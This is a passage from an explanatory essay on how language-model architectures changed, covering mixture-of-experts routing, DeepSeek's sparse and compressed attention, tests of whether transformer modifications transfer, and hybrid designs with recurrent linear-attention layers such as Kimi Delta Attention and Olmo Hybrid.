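where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, an ordinary feed-forward network, and G(x)ᵢ is its weight. The gate multiplies x by a matrix to get one score per expert, adds some random noise, keeps the k highest scores and applies a softmax to those. If k is 2 and four experts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.3 and −0.5, their weights are 0.73, 0.27, 0 and 0. The computer skips every expert with a weight of zero, so a layer can hold thousands of experts and do the work of only a few.

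In an ordinary network, adding parameters adds computation for every word. To test the effect of parameters alone, Shazeer and colleagues kept computation at about eight million operations per word and varied the number of experts. The model that used 4 of its 4,096 experts for each word had a perplexity 24% lower than models with the same computation and far fewer parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. In another comparison, a model with 4.3 billion parameters slightly beat the best published LSTM after both had made ten passes through the data, with a perplexity of 34.1 against 34.7. It used 6% of the LSTM's computation.

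These experts sat between two LSTM layers, but the design did not depend on the LSTM. It required only that every expert accept and return vectors of the same size. The LSTM was slightly inconvenient, because the experts could process a passage's words together only after it had finished the passage. Google's GShard (2020) and Switch Transformer (2021) replaced the transformer's feed-forward step with experts, and Switch Transformer simplified the routing by sending each token to a single expert. Noam Shazeer worked on both papers and on the original transformer.

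MoE therefore remained in use after the LSTM declined. Developers can reuse an idea from one architecture in another, so a brain-inspired component that first appeared in a language model could also outlast that model.

### Keeping every expert in use

Uncorrected, the gate tends to settle on the same few experts. Those experts then receive more training and improve, so the gate chooses them more often. Shazeer and colleagues countered this with an extra term in the loss. They added up the gate's weights for each expert over a batch of examples and penalised the variance of these totals, divided by the square of their mean. Four experts with totals of 10 each incur no penalty. If the totals are 37, 1, 1 and 1, the mean is still 10, but the penalty is 2.43 times a constant they set by hand.

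Such a penalty can pull the gate away from the expert that would have predicted best. The Chinese company DeepSeek relies mainly on a different method, described in its report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). To select experts, the model adds a small correction to each one's score. After every training step, the training software raises the correction for underused experts and lowers it for overused ones. The uncorrected scores still determine how much each selected expert contributes.

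MoE caused trouble elsewhere too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on an earlier model, describes sudden jumps in the loss during training. The company traced these to extreme values in the MoE layers, which routing seemed to make worse. One remedy was to select experts using a slightly older copy of the weights, though DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why this works. In reinforcement learning, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them could send the same token to different experts. Training then adjusted experts that had not produced the answer. DeepSeek fixed this by recording the routes and reusing them in training. In Henderson and Clark's terms, MoE looked like a modular change, but some of its links to other components also had to change.

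K3, which Kimi (2026), the AI brand of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, announced as its most capable model, shows how far developers have taken the idea. The model, which also contains recurrent layers, has 2.8 trillion parameters and runs 16 of 896 experts, or one in 56. About 104 billion parameters are active for each token. Let E be the number of parameters in the 896 experts and R the number in everything else, both in billions. If the experts are equal in size and everything else runs for every token, then

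E + R = 2,800
E/56 + R = 104

The solution is E ≈ 2,745 and R ≈ 55, so each token uses about 49 billion parameters from the experts and 55 billion from the rest of the network, including attention. A model of the same size without MoE would do about 27 times as much arithmetic per token. The saving applies only to arithmetic, since the hardware still has to hold all 2.8 trillion parameters, and Kimi recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked accelerator chips. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses a similar share of its parameters for each token, 49 billion out of 1.6 trillion.

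### Storing less for each token

Attention has two costs that grow with the length of the text, the memory for the KV cache and the computation of comparing tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* distinguishes three ways to shrink the cache, whose savings multiply:

| What to reduce | How | Designs |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each stored entry | Attention heads share keys and values, or the model stores a compressed version | Grouped-query attention, multi-head latent attention |
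| Number of entries per layer | The model merges several neighbouring tokens into one entry | Compressed attention in DeepSeek-V4 |
| Number of layers that keep their own entries | Later layers reuse the entries of earlier ones | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |

An attention layer runs many attention computations, called heads, in parallel. If a layer has 32 heads, each with its own 128-number key and 128-number value, it stores 32 × 128 × 2 = 8,192 numbers per token. In grouped-query attention, which Joshua Ainslie and colleagues at Google published in 2023, several heads share one key and one value. With eight groups of four heads, the layer stores 2,048 numbers per token. Each head keeps its own queries, so heads in the same group can still assign different weights to earlier tokens.

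DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (2024) stores a single short vector for each token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. If h is the token's vector, the layer computes

c = W h
k(i) = Aᵢ c and v(i) = Bᵢ c for each head i

where W, Aᵢ and Bᵢ are learned matrices. The cache needs to hold only c, apart from a little information about position. If c has 512 numbers, it takes a quarter of the memory of the eight-group design, yet every head has keys and values of its own. The cost is that all of them depend on the same 512 numbers.

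Both designs leave the number of comparisons alone, and the layer still weighs every earlier token. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which the company introduced in V3.2, reduces that work in three steps:

1. A small auxiliary network, the indexer, gives every earlier token s a score for the current token t: I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ(t) × ReLU(qⱼ(t) · kⱼ(s)). The sum runs over the indexer's own few heads, each with its short queries and keys and a weight w, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.
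2. The layer selects the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
3. Ordinary attention runs on the selected tokens only.

At the end of a text of 131,072 tokens, the main attention computation processes one in 64 stored entries. The indexer still scores every earlier token, so the total work still grows with the square of the length. But each score takes very little compute, because the indexer has few heads and uses low-precision numbers.

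### A graft onto a trained model

DeepSeek built V3.2 by changing the attention in V3.1-Terminus and keeping the weights, instead of training a new model from scratch. V3.1-Terminus was a finished descendant of V3 that used ordinary attention over multi-head latent entries.

DeepSeek first trained only the new indexer, with the rest of the model frozen and the old attention still running. For each token, it added up the attention weights of all the heads to measure how much the model used each earlier token, then trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to reproduce that distribution. DeepSeek then switched on the selection of 2,048 tokens and trained all the weights on another 943.7 billion tokens, so that the rest of the network could adapt. During this stage the indexer kept learning from the attention weights, while the main model learned only from predicting text. Post-training followed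 as usual. Even the second stage used far fewer tokens than the 32 trillion or more on which DeepSeek pretrained each V4 model.

The sparse model performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus in DeepSeek's own tests, on short and long texts, and needed much less computation on long ones. In November 2025 the two models had closely matched ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between answers from anonymous models, and the sparse model scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long documents. DeepSeek had hoped only to match V3.1-Terminus's quality while saving computation.

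This procedure has precedents in speech recognition and chess, where the old part also supplied the training targets for the new one. Other groups have repeated it. *LatentIndex* (2026) trained indexers with the weights of DeepSeek-V2-Lite frozen, then let the rest of the model adapt. The Chinese company MiniMax, which has changed its approach to attention more than once, converts models with full attention in a similar way, according to *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026).

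MiniMax also found that starting a new model's training with a short warm-up of full attention gave better results on both short and long texts. Attention weights change rapidly in the first few hundred steps, when an untrained indexer would often pick the wrong tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with full attention for its first trillion tokens before turning on sparse attention, but used sparse attention from the start for V4.1-Flash. The two companies' results don't necessarily conflict, because every layer of V4.1-Flash can also attend to a window of recent tokens, which may be enough for the early stage of training. Within about a year, DeepSeek had gone from using full attention in its finished models to using it only early in training, and then to training without it.

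### Compressing older text

V3.2 still stored an entry for every token in every layer, which becomes a problem for long documents and for software agents that work through hundreds of steps. V4, whose two versions can process texts of a million tokens, merges entries. Its layers mostly alternate between two designs:

- **Compressed sparse attention** merges every 4 tokens into one entry, using learned weights that determine how much each token contributes. An indexer then selects the best 1,024 entries in V4-Pro, or 512 in the smaller V4-Flash, and attention runs on those.
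- **Heavily compressed attention** merges every 128 tokens into one entry and has no indexer. Attention runs on all the merged entries.

After a million tokens, a sparse layer holds about 250,000 entries and attends to 1,024 of them, while a heavily compressed layer holds about 7,800 and attends to them all. Every layer also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent words usually matter most for predicting the next one, and because a token cannot use the merged entry for its own block, which may contain later tokens.

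Because the two kinds of layer alternate, the model stores on average about one entry per layer for every eight tokens. Each merged entry also serves as both key and value for all the heads. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, at a million tokens V4-Pro uses 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its KV cache, even though it activates 49 billion parameters to V3.2's 37 billion. V4-Flash uses 10% of the computation and 7% of the cache. These are DeepSeek's estimates, and V3.2 was built for texts of about 128,000 tokens, so the comparison relies partly on extrapolation.

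In exchange for these savings, the model has access to older text only in compressed form, as Sebastian Raschka, who writes guides to language-model architectures, points out. The savings also depend on good software. *StreamIndex* (2026) reports that every public implementation of V4's sparse design known to its authors ran out of memory on a single high-end GPU at 64,000 tokens, before computing any attention. At that length, V4-Flash's 64 indexer heads score every pair of token and merged entry, which makes almost 69 billion scores, and a program that computes them all at once has to hold them all in memory.

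DeepSeek dropped heavily compressed attention after one generation. Its V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, instead lets later layers reuse stored entries, and sometimes the selection of entries, from earlier layers. Excluding the window of recent tokens, its cache takes 890 bytes per token, about 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model. At that rate, a million tokens take less than one gigabyte instead of roughly 390.

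DeepSeek now describes V4 as a network that mainly processes nearby text, supplemented by a compressed summary of everything else. The 2017 transformer connected every word directly to every other word, so much of the original idea is gone. V4 keeps the basic operation of comparing a query with keys and taking a weighted sum of values. DeepSeek made these changes one at a time, and each left the rest of the model working.

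### Even the plus sign changed

V4 also altered the residual connection, the plus sign in x ← x + F(x) that lets engineers insert new components. Where an ordinary transformer carries one vector per token between layers, V4 carries four, which form the rows of a matrix X. Each layer updates them with

X ← B X + C F(A X)

A combines the four vectors into a single input, A X, for the attention or feed-forward step F. C distributes the output of F among the four, and B mixes the four with one another. The components inside the layer can stay the same because A X has the same width as the old input.

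An earlier version of this idea, hyper-connections, let B take any values, and DeepSeek found that training often became unstable in models with many layers. Repeated multiplication by B is a likely reason. If B made the vectors 10% larger at each layer, they would grow more than 300-fold over V4-Pro's 61 layers. DeepSeek therefore forces the entries of B to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to one, so B can mix the vectors but not amplify them.

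DeepSeek also changed the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The usual optimizer, AdamW, sets the size of each weight's change from that weight's past gradients. Muon, which V4 uses for most of its weights, rescales the update to a whole matrix so that its independent directions have roughly equal strength. The company reports faster and more stable learning with Muon.

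### Most proposals fail

A list of successful additions overstates how readily transformers absorb new ideas, because it leaves out the ideas that nobody adopted. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested more than 40 modifications at Google. Their baseline was an encoder-decoder transformer with 223 million parameters. They applied each modification to it in the same software, kept the training settings fixed, and held either the number of parameters or the amount of computation roughly constant. They pretrained the models on web text and tested them on language understanding, summarisation and question answering, and they trained separate models on English-to-German translation.

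Most of the modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mainly of three kinds: small changes, such as a different activation function or normalisation; changes that added parameters or slowed the model down; and ideas that originated in the software the team was using. MoE and Switch Transformer were among the winners, but they belonged to both of the last two groups, and their inventors were among the co-authors. That would be a good reason to doubt the result if only Google had built successful MoE models, but DeepSeek and Kimi have since made MoE work in their own software, at thousands of times the scale.

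Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct. Fixed settings may still have disadvantaged designs that need different ones. To check this, the team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly. By a later count, 23 of them did worse than the baseline.

That count comes from Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent, who repeated the exercise with newer ideas in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They compared an unmodified model of 1.2 billion parameters with 19 modified ones, each trained on 23 billion tokens. (Their headline figure of 20 modifications includes the unmodified model.) They measured accuracy on 12 benchmarks and trained the unmodified model three times to see how much scores vary by chance. Six modified models scored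 above the range of chance variation, six below it and seven within it.

With 19 comparisons, however, there is a 62% probability that at least one useless idea will pass an ordinary significance test. After the team corrected for this, only two improvements remained. One was Softpick, which sets attention weights below the average to zero and raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The other was HybridNorm, which changes where the network rescales its vectors. Training with HybridNorm broke down in all three attempts at three billion parameters.

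In the larger experiment, all seven promising modifications that finished training at three billion parameters beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points, although the team trained that baseline only once. One of them, normalising queries and keys before comparing them, resembles a step in V4's attention. A few small gains may therefore be real even though a strict test at 1.2 billion parameters did not detect them.

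Two of the modifications that did badly are related to parts of current large models. Hyper-connections lowered accuracy by two points and broke down at the larger size. Attention residuals, which K3 uses, let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, and they lowered accuracy by about six points. The Tencent team accepts that such ideas may help only in much larger models, and their version of hyper-connections left out part of the original design. DeepSeek's constraint on B addresses the instability that the team observed. The results are therefore weak evidence against V4 or K3, but they show that a published idea can fail in a competent reimplementation.

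These tests would also have failed to show the benefit of sparse attention. Zhao and colleagues trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, and Narang and colleagues on passages of up to 512. A layer that selects 2,048 tokens would have selected all of them and used extra computation to run the indexer. Such tests look for better answers with the same computing resources, whereas most of the attention designs that DeepSeek adopted give similarly good answers with far fewer resources on long texts.

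The survival rate limits how strongly the list of additions supports the argument for a hybrid, because ideas that work well only in a different kind of network would fail these tests and never be listed. Sparse attention was unusually easy to add because it could be trained using the attention it replaced.

Large models reveal little about which changes matter. V4-Flash has about a third as many active parameters as V3.2 and beats it on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks for pretrained models, but DeepSeek changed the attention, the residual connection, the optimizer and the training data between the two. A laboratory can vary one of these at a time in a small model, though some of the benefits may not appear at that size. Doing the same in a model of a trillion parameters is hardly practical.

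## Has recurrence returned as a part of the transformer or as its rival?

Sparse and compressed attention reduce the computing resources needed to process long texts, but the model's memory still grows as the text gets longer. A recurrent layer's memory has a fixed size. Nine years after the transformer dropped recurrence, recurrent layers are back in some of the largest models with published weights. Engineers usually call these layers linear attention. They came out of an attempt to simplify attention and are not LSTMs.

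### Attention without the softmax

In ordinary attention, the softmax makes each weight depend on all the other scores. The layer cannot combine the earlier tokens until it knows the query, and it therefore has to keep every key and value. In 2020 Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues worked out what happens if the softmax goes. In the simplest version, the weight is just the dot product of query and key, and the output for token t can be rearranged:

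y(t) = Σⱼ v(j) [k(j) · q(t)] = [ Σⱼ v(j) k(j)ᵀ ] q(t)

Here v(j) k(j)ᵀ is a matrix that contains the product of every number in the value with every number in the key. The query now stands outside the sum. The layer can add up the matrices as it reads and throw the keys and values away:

S(t) = S(t−1) + v(t) k(t)ᵀ
y(t) = S(t) q(t)

The matrix S is a recurrent memory, although the formula began as attention. Each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, so the total grows in proportion to the text's length rather than its square. Jürgen Schmidhuber explored a similar memory in the early 1990s under the name fast weights.

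### Correcting and forgetting

A small example shows a weakness of the additive update. Each key has two numbers, and each value is a single temperature. The key for "kettle" is (1, 0) and the key for "mug" is (0.6, 0.8), so they overlap somewhat. In the text, the kettle is first at 20 degrees and later at 90, and then the mug is at 50. S starts as (0, 0), and the layer reads a temperature back by multiplying S by the key.

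| After reading | S, additive update | S, delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle at 20 | (20, 0) | (20, 0) |
| Kettle at 90 | (110, 0) | (90, 0) |
| Mug at 50 | (140, 40) | (87.6, −3.2) |
| Kettle now reads | 140 | 87.6 |
| Mug now reads | 116 | 50 |

The additive memory has added the kettle's two temperatures together and then mixed in part of the mug's. The delta rule, used in a design called DeltaNet, avoids most of this by first looking up what the memory already holds for the key and then writing only the difference:

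S(t) = S(t−1) + β [v − S(t−1) k] kᵀ

For each token, the network computes a number β that sets how much of the error to correct; the table uses 1. When the kettle reaches 90, the memory returns 20, so the layer adds 70. The mug's entry then changes the kettle's slightly because their keys overlap, but 87.6 is much closer to the truth than 140. The delta rule is one step of gradient descent on the error in the stored value, so the layer does a small amount of learning while it reads. This learning changes only S, which lasts only for the conversation, and leaves the model's weights frozen.

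A memory that only corrects entries still keeps everything that nobody corrects. Gated DeltaNet adds a forgetting factor α between 0 and 1, which the network also computes for each token:

S(t) = α S(t−1) (I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ

I is the identity matrix, and with α = 1 this is the delta rule. If α is 0.9 for some unrelated next token, the kettle's reading fades from 87.6 to 78.8 and the mug's from 50 to 45. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which Moonshot developed, gives each number in the key its own forgetting factor. With factors of 1 and 0.5, the memory goes from (87.6, −3.2) to (87.6, −1.6), so the kettle's reading stays at 87.6 and the mug's drifts only to 51.3. Other designs control forgetting less finely. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) presents Ring-Linear-2.0, a model that uses a fixed rate of forgetting.

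In principle, these formulas also remove the problem that made the LSTM slow to train. An LSTM puts its previous state through a non-linear function, so a computer cannot combine its steps in advance. In Gated DeltaNet, each token multiplies the old state by one matrix and adds another, and neither depends on the state. If two tokens have matrices M₁, N₁ and M₂, N₂, their joint effect is

(S M₁ + N₁) M₂ + N₂ = S (M₁M₂) + (N₁M₂ + N₂)

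The computer can work out M₁M₂ and N₁M₂ + N₂ before it knows S, so it can process a whole chunk of text in parallel and pass the state from chunk to chunk.

### A matrix against a million entries

Each KDA head has keys and values of 128 numbers, so its memory is a 128 × 128 matrix, or 16,384 numbers. An ordinary attention head of the same size stores 256 numbers for every token, so the two use the same amount of memory after 64 tokens. After a million tokens, the ordinary head's KV cache holds 256 million numbers, about 15,600 times as many as the KDA head's matrix. At two bytes per number, that is 512 megabytes against 33 kilobytes. According to the codepointer newsletter's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, K3 uses a matrix of this size for each recurrent head. K3's actual saving is smaller than 15,600 times because its attention layers store compressed entries.

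Recurrence has a smaller memory advantage over forms of attention already designed to save memory. For a text of about 32,000 tokens, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that a layer of grouped-query attention stores 128 MiB (a MiB is about a million bytes). A layer of sliding-window attention, which attends only to the latest 4,096 tokens, stores 16 MiB, and a recurrent Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 MiB.

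Small size also limits what the memory can hold. A space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 keys at right angles to each other. Any further key overlaps with some of the old ones, as the mug's did with the kettle's, and writing it disturbs them. Having many heads and layers helps, but a model's total memory is still fixed, while a text can be any length. Copying and exact recall are therefore hard for purely recurrent models. Moonshot tested this with a task in which a small network read a random sequence, such as O G R S U N E, and had to write it backwards. Attention can look up each letter in the sequence, but a recurrent layer has to have stored them all in its memory.

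### Why the recurrent models of 2023 and 2024 fell short

Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba, published in December 2023, was the best-known attempt to do without attention. It descends from state-space models, which engineers had long used to describe systems that change over time. Mamba updates a hidden state with h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t), where the network computes A and B from the current token and so chooses what to keep. Its successor, Mamba-2, can be written with the same kind of matrix memory as linear attention:

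S(t) = α S(t−1) + β v kᵀ

This has a forgetting factor but no delta rule, so a head can replace the kettle's old temperature only by fading its whole memory, including what it stored about the mug.

Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *Olmo Hybrid* who writes Interconnects, recalls that Mamba and StripedHyena attracted enormous attention at the end of 2023 and then faded. He blames awkward implementations, poor software and training problems, and also says the models "fell over a bit when scaled up". Early hybrids had the same trouble, so adding a few attention layers did not fix this.

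The update rule seems to have been part of the problem. In *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot's 2025 paper on KDA, Mamba-2 failed all three of Moonshot's memory tasks: reversing a sequence, looking up values by key, and keeping track of 64 stacks of items. KDA did best on all three. Moonshot invented KDA, and these networks had only two layers, so the result is suggestive at most. But another group reached a similar judgement of Mamba-2 with much larger experiments.

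### Olmo Hybrid

Olmo Hybrid is unusually informative because the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the training code and data of its Olmo language models. Olmo Hybrid is nearly the same model as the earlier Olmo 3 7B, with about seven billion parameters and almost identical pretraining data. Merrill and colleagues replaced the sliding-window attention in three of every four Olmo 3 layers with Gated DeltaNet and kept full attention in the rest.

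They first trained smaller models of several designs at a range of sizes. Interconnects gives the order, from best to worst:

1. three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer
2. Gated DeltaNet only
3. an ordinary transformer
4. a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention
5. Mamba-2 only

The gaps persisted as models and budgets grew, which matters because the LSTM's disadvantage had grown with scale. Mixing recurrence with attention didn't help by itself, since the Mamba-2 hybrid did worse than the transformer, while the purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet did better. It is uncertain how much of this carries over to other laboratories' training recipes. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and IBM's Granite 4 both use Mamba layers alongside attention, presumably because their developers saw an advantage in it.

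In the full run of six trillion tokens, Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer tokens, which is why Lambert describes a roughly twofold gain in training efficiency. The gain was smaller when measured by loss on web text, where the hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens to match Olmo 3, making it about one and a half times as efficient. Straight after pretraining, the hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 on mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) and lower on code (17.1 against 19.6). A further stage of training on selected data put it ahead on both.

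On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts in a long text, the results were:

| Model and method of extending it to long texts | 4,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, position encoding stretched | 95.8 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, position encoding stretched | 92.8 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, position encoding removed | 92.2 | 85.0 |

The transformer did better on short texts and clearly worse on long ones. But it used sliding windows in most layers, and those windows could not reach most of a 64,000-token text. A transformer with full attention in every layer might have done better at that length.

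Removing the position encoding helped more than just keeping the recurrent layers' advantage. The recurrent layers brought back into the network keep track of word order, so the remaining attention layers don't need explicit position values.

Merrill and colleagues also have a theory of why the hybrid learns more from each token. Ordinary transformers struggle to track something that changes step by step. The researchers' version of Gated DeltaNet replaces β with 2β in the erase step, so a layer can flip the sign of a stored entry as well as erase it. The flip happens when β is close to 1. A network could store 1 for "the light is on" and flip its sign each time the text mentions someone pressing the switch. They prove that hybrids can represent some problems related to running computer code that neither attention nor Gated DeltaNet can represent alone. They argue that a network able to express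 more tasks should also learn unrelated ones more efficiently.

That last step is the weakest, and the proof is conditional. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) notes that part of the proof depends on an unproven conjecture in complexity theory, and gives a different separation that does not. Neither proof applies directly to a real network trained by gradient descent. The measured gain in efficiency is much better evidence than the explanation for it.

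The gains shrank in post-training. With the procedure developed for Olmo 3, the hybrid did substantially better on knowledge and substantially worse on extended reasoning. Lambert's best guess is that a different base model needs different training examples, because much of the early post-training data consists of answers from stronger models, and answers that suit one model may not suit another. To get stable results from the hybrid, his team also had to switch off two optimisations in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and store the recurrent state at higher precision, because scores otherwise dropped sharply. As a result, reinforcement learning took more compute for the hybrid than for the older transformer, although the texts were of a kind that should have favoured the hybrid.

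### Kimi Linear

Moonshot had a more favourable experience, possibly because it wrote its own software for the new layers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, first looked for the best proportion of recurrent layers. They trained small models with the same amount of computation and measured perplexity on text unlike the training data:

| KDA layers for each attention layer | Perplexity (lower is better) |
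|---|---|
| None | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

Models with one to seven recurrent layers per attention layer had almost the same quality, so an engineer can choose a ratio within that range largely on cost. With fifteen recurrent layers per attention layer, the model did worse than with attention alone.

For the main comparison, the company trained three models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. Each had 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active for each token. One model used full attention in every layer, with DeepSeek's compressed entries. The other two used three recurrent layers for each attention layer. The recurrent layers were Gated DeltaNet in one model and KDA in the other.

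| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | KDA hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions), after pretraining | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| EvalPlus (programming), after pretraining | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), after instruction training | 57.1 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| EvalPlus, after instruction training | 62.6 | 62.5 | 61.0 |
| Average of long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

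The KDA hybrid won most of the comparisons but lost narrowly to full attention on LiveBench, a general test, and on three of the eight long-text results. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, with the same settings for both models, its accuracy rose faster than the full-attention model's. This is the opposite of what happened with Olmo Hybrid in extended reasoning. The two teams used different recurrent layers, data and software, so nobody can tell which of these caused the difference.

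The advantage on long texts depended on the type of recurrent layer and on position encoding. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid did worse there than full attention, and so did a KDA hybrid that averaged 51.8 and kept the position encoding in its attention layers. The version that beat full attention had no position encoding. Replacing three attention layers with recurrent ones and changing nothing else would have made the model slightly worse on long texts, which hybrids were meant to handle better.

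Moonshot had an interest in the outcome, but one reason to take its comparisons seriously is that it tuned the settings on full-attention models at five sizes, then reused them unchanged for the hybrids. The two designs ran at similar speeds up to about 16,000 tokens. At a million tokens, the hybrid processed input 2.9 times as fast and generated output up to six times as fast. Its KV cache was up to 75% smaller, as expected, since three in four of its layers don't use one.

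### MiniMax changes its mind

MiniMax took up linear attention before Moonshot, used it in large models, and then abandoned it. Its 2025 models Text-01 and M1 combined full attention with a form of linear attention that the company called Lightning Attention. M2, released later that year, used only full attention. So many people asked why the company had gone backwards that its head of pretraining, Haohai Sun, wrote an answer titled *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

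When MiniMax was developing Text-01, its small hybrid models did as well as full attention on the standard tests of the time. Clear deficits appeared only at larger scale, in multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to combine several facts to reach an answer. The company built a measure of this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But Sun didn't know whether the measure would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses. Harder tasks also take far more computation to distinguish a real difference between two designs from chance, which makes it harder to study designs meant to save computation.

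There were engineering problems too:

- Linear attention was much more sensitive to rounding than full attention, and M1 ran into serious precision trouble in reinforcement learning.
- Many linear designs spend most of their time moving data between memory and processor, and leave much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused.
- MiniMax had no good way yet to reuse text that the server had already processed.

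In theory, linear attention takes less compute than full attention once a sequence reaches a few thousand tokens. M2's developers had not done the work needed to achieve this in practice. Sun thought all these problems could be solved and said the company was still working on efficient attention.

He also said that MiniMax had tried a shortcut, taking a model trained with full attention and continuing to train it with sliding windows in part of the network. Performance fell noticeably as texts grew longer. Sun's explanation is that the attention heads that retrieve information from far back form early in pretraining, and later training can hardly change them. DeepSeek did succeed in adding sparse attention to a finished model, probably because its indexer learned from those heads which old tokens they needed, whereas a sliding window discards old tokens regardless.

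In 2026, M3 used sparse attention. Its design, described in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens and selects 16 of them, so ordinary attention runs on at most 2,048 tokens. Sun and the other developers chose it partly because it could reuse existing software and hardware for the softmax. In a test model with 109 billion parameters, it performed about as well as grouped-query attention with 1/28 of the attention computation at a million tokens. MiniMax says that M3, which has about 428 billion parameters, processes a million-token text 9 times as fast as M2 and generates text 15 times as fast.

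Within about two years, MiniMax moved from recurrence to full attention and then to sparse attention, which needs less computation. It treated recurrence as one of several ways to save computation and chose a better-supported one. The drawback of sparse attention is memory use, since a layer must still keep entries for tokens it might select later.

Sun and Merrill also disagree about whether efficient attention can help a model learn from fewer training tokens. Sun argued that its purpose is to save compute, and that anyone who wants the same quality from fewer tokens should look elsewhere. But Olmo Hybrid needed about half as many tokens as the transformer to reach the same MMLU score. A difference in the layers may explain part of the disagreement. MiniMax's Lightning Attention has no delta rule, and Olmo's own ranking put recurrent layers without one below the transformer. If that is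 right, MiniMax's experience is better evidence about the linear attention of early 2025 than about recurrence. But Olmo Hybrid is small, and MiniMax's problems appeared only when its models became large.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

The largest test so far is Kimi K3, from July 2026. Of its 93 layers, 69 use KDA and 24 use compressed full attention. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware, every fourth layer and the last one use full attention. K3 keeps the three-to-one pattern of the 2025 experiments but has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 58 times as many as the model used there. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear.

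K3 accepts texts of up to a million tokens, and at its release Moonshot claimed that it beat every model the company had tested except Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi reports that K3 converts compute into ability about two and a half times as efficiently as its predecessor K2. That figure combines the effects of the recurrent layers, the attention residuals, the larger number of experts, and better data and training, so KDA's share is unknown. K3 does show that a hybrid can work at this scale, which many people had doubted after the experience of 2024, and with good reason given MiniMax's experience.

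Moonshot also had to solve the problem of reusing processed text, which Sun had listed. When someone asks a coding assistant a follow-up question, most of what the server receives is text it has already read. With ordinary attention, each entry in the KV cache belongs to one token, so the server can reuse the entries and resume wherever the new text begins to differ. A recurrent state blends all the tokens up to a point, so the server can resume only from points where it saved a copy. Moonshot wrote software to handle this and contributed it to vLLM. It reports that more than 90% of the input to its service in coding work comes from the cache, and it charges $0.30 per million tokens for that input, against $3.00 for the rest. Without the new software, the recurrent layers could easily have cost Moonshot more than they saved.

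Moonshot says that an early version of K3 did most of the optimisation of the team's GPU code in the last stages of development. If language models can write this kind of software well, immature tools will be less of an obstacle to future unusual designs, including those that have less in common with a transformer.

Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Raschka compared it with K3 and found the same 69 KDA layers, but the other 24 had changed from full attention to DeepSeek Sparse Attention. In those 24 layers, an indexer now selects at most 2,048 earlier tokens for each query to attend to, about one in 490 at a million tokens, whereas K3 could attend to all of them. An earlier token that the indexer skips at one step can still be selected at the next.

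K3.1 Pro uses both recurrence and sparse attention, which had looked like competitors after MiniMax chose sparse attention over recurrence. Raschka describes GLM-5.3-Flash, from another Chinese developer, as a similar combination of KDA with compressed and sparse attention. Plausibly, the recurrent layers maintain a running summary that takes little compute, and the sparse layers retrieve exact details that the summary has lost.

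Developers with fewer resources than Moonshot have also adopted the three-to-one pattern. Solar Open 2, a Korean model with 250 billion parameters, uses it with Olmo's sign-flipping version of the delta rule and no position encoding. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that this design needs about a quarter of the memory and computation of an all-softmax design at a million tokens. Because the architecture changed, only about 2.3% of the model's parameters could start from the weights of Solar Open 1. DeepSeek, by contrast, kept nearly all of an existing model when it added sparse attention. So far, adding recurrent layers has required something close to a new pretraining run.

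### Is K3.1 Pro still a transformer?

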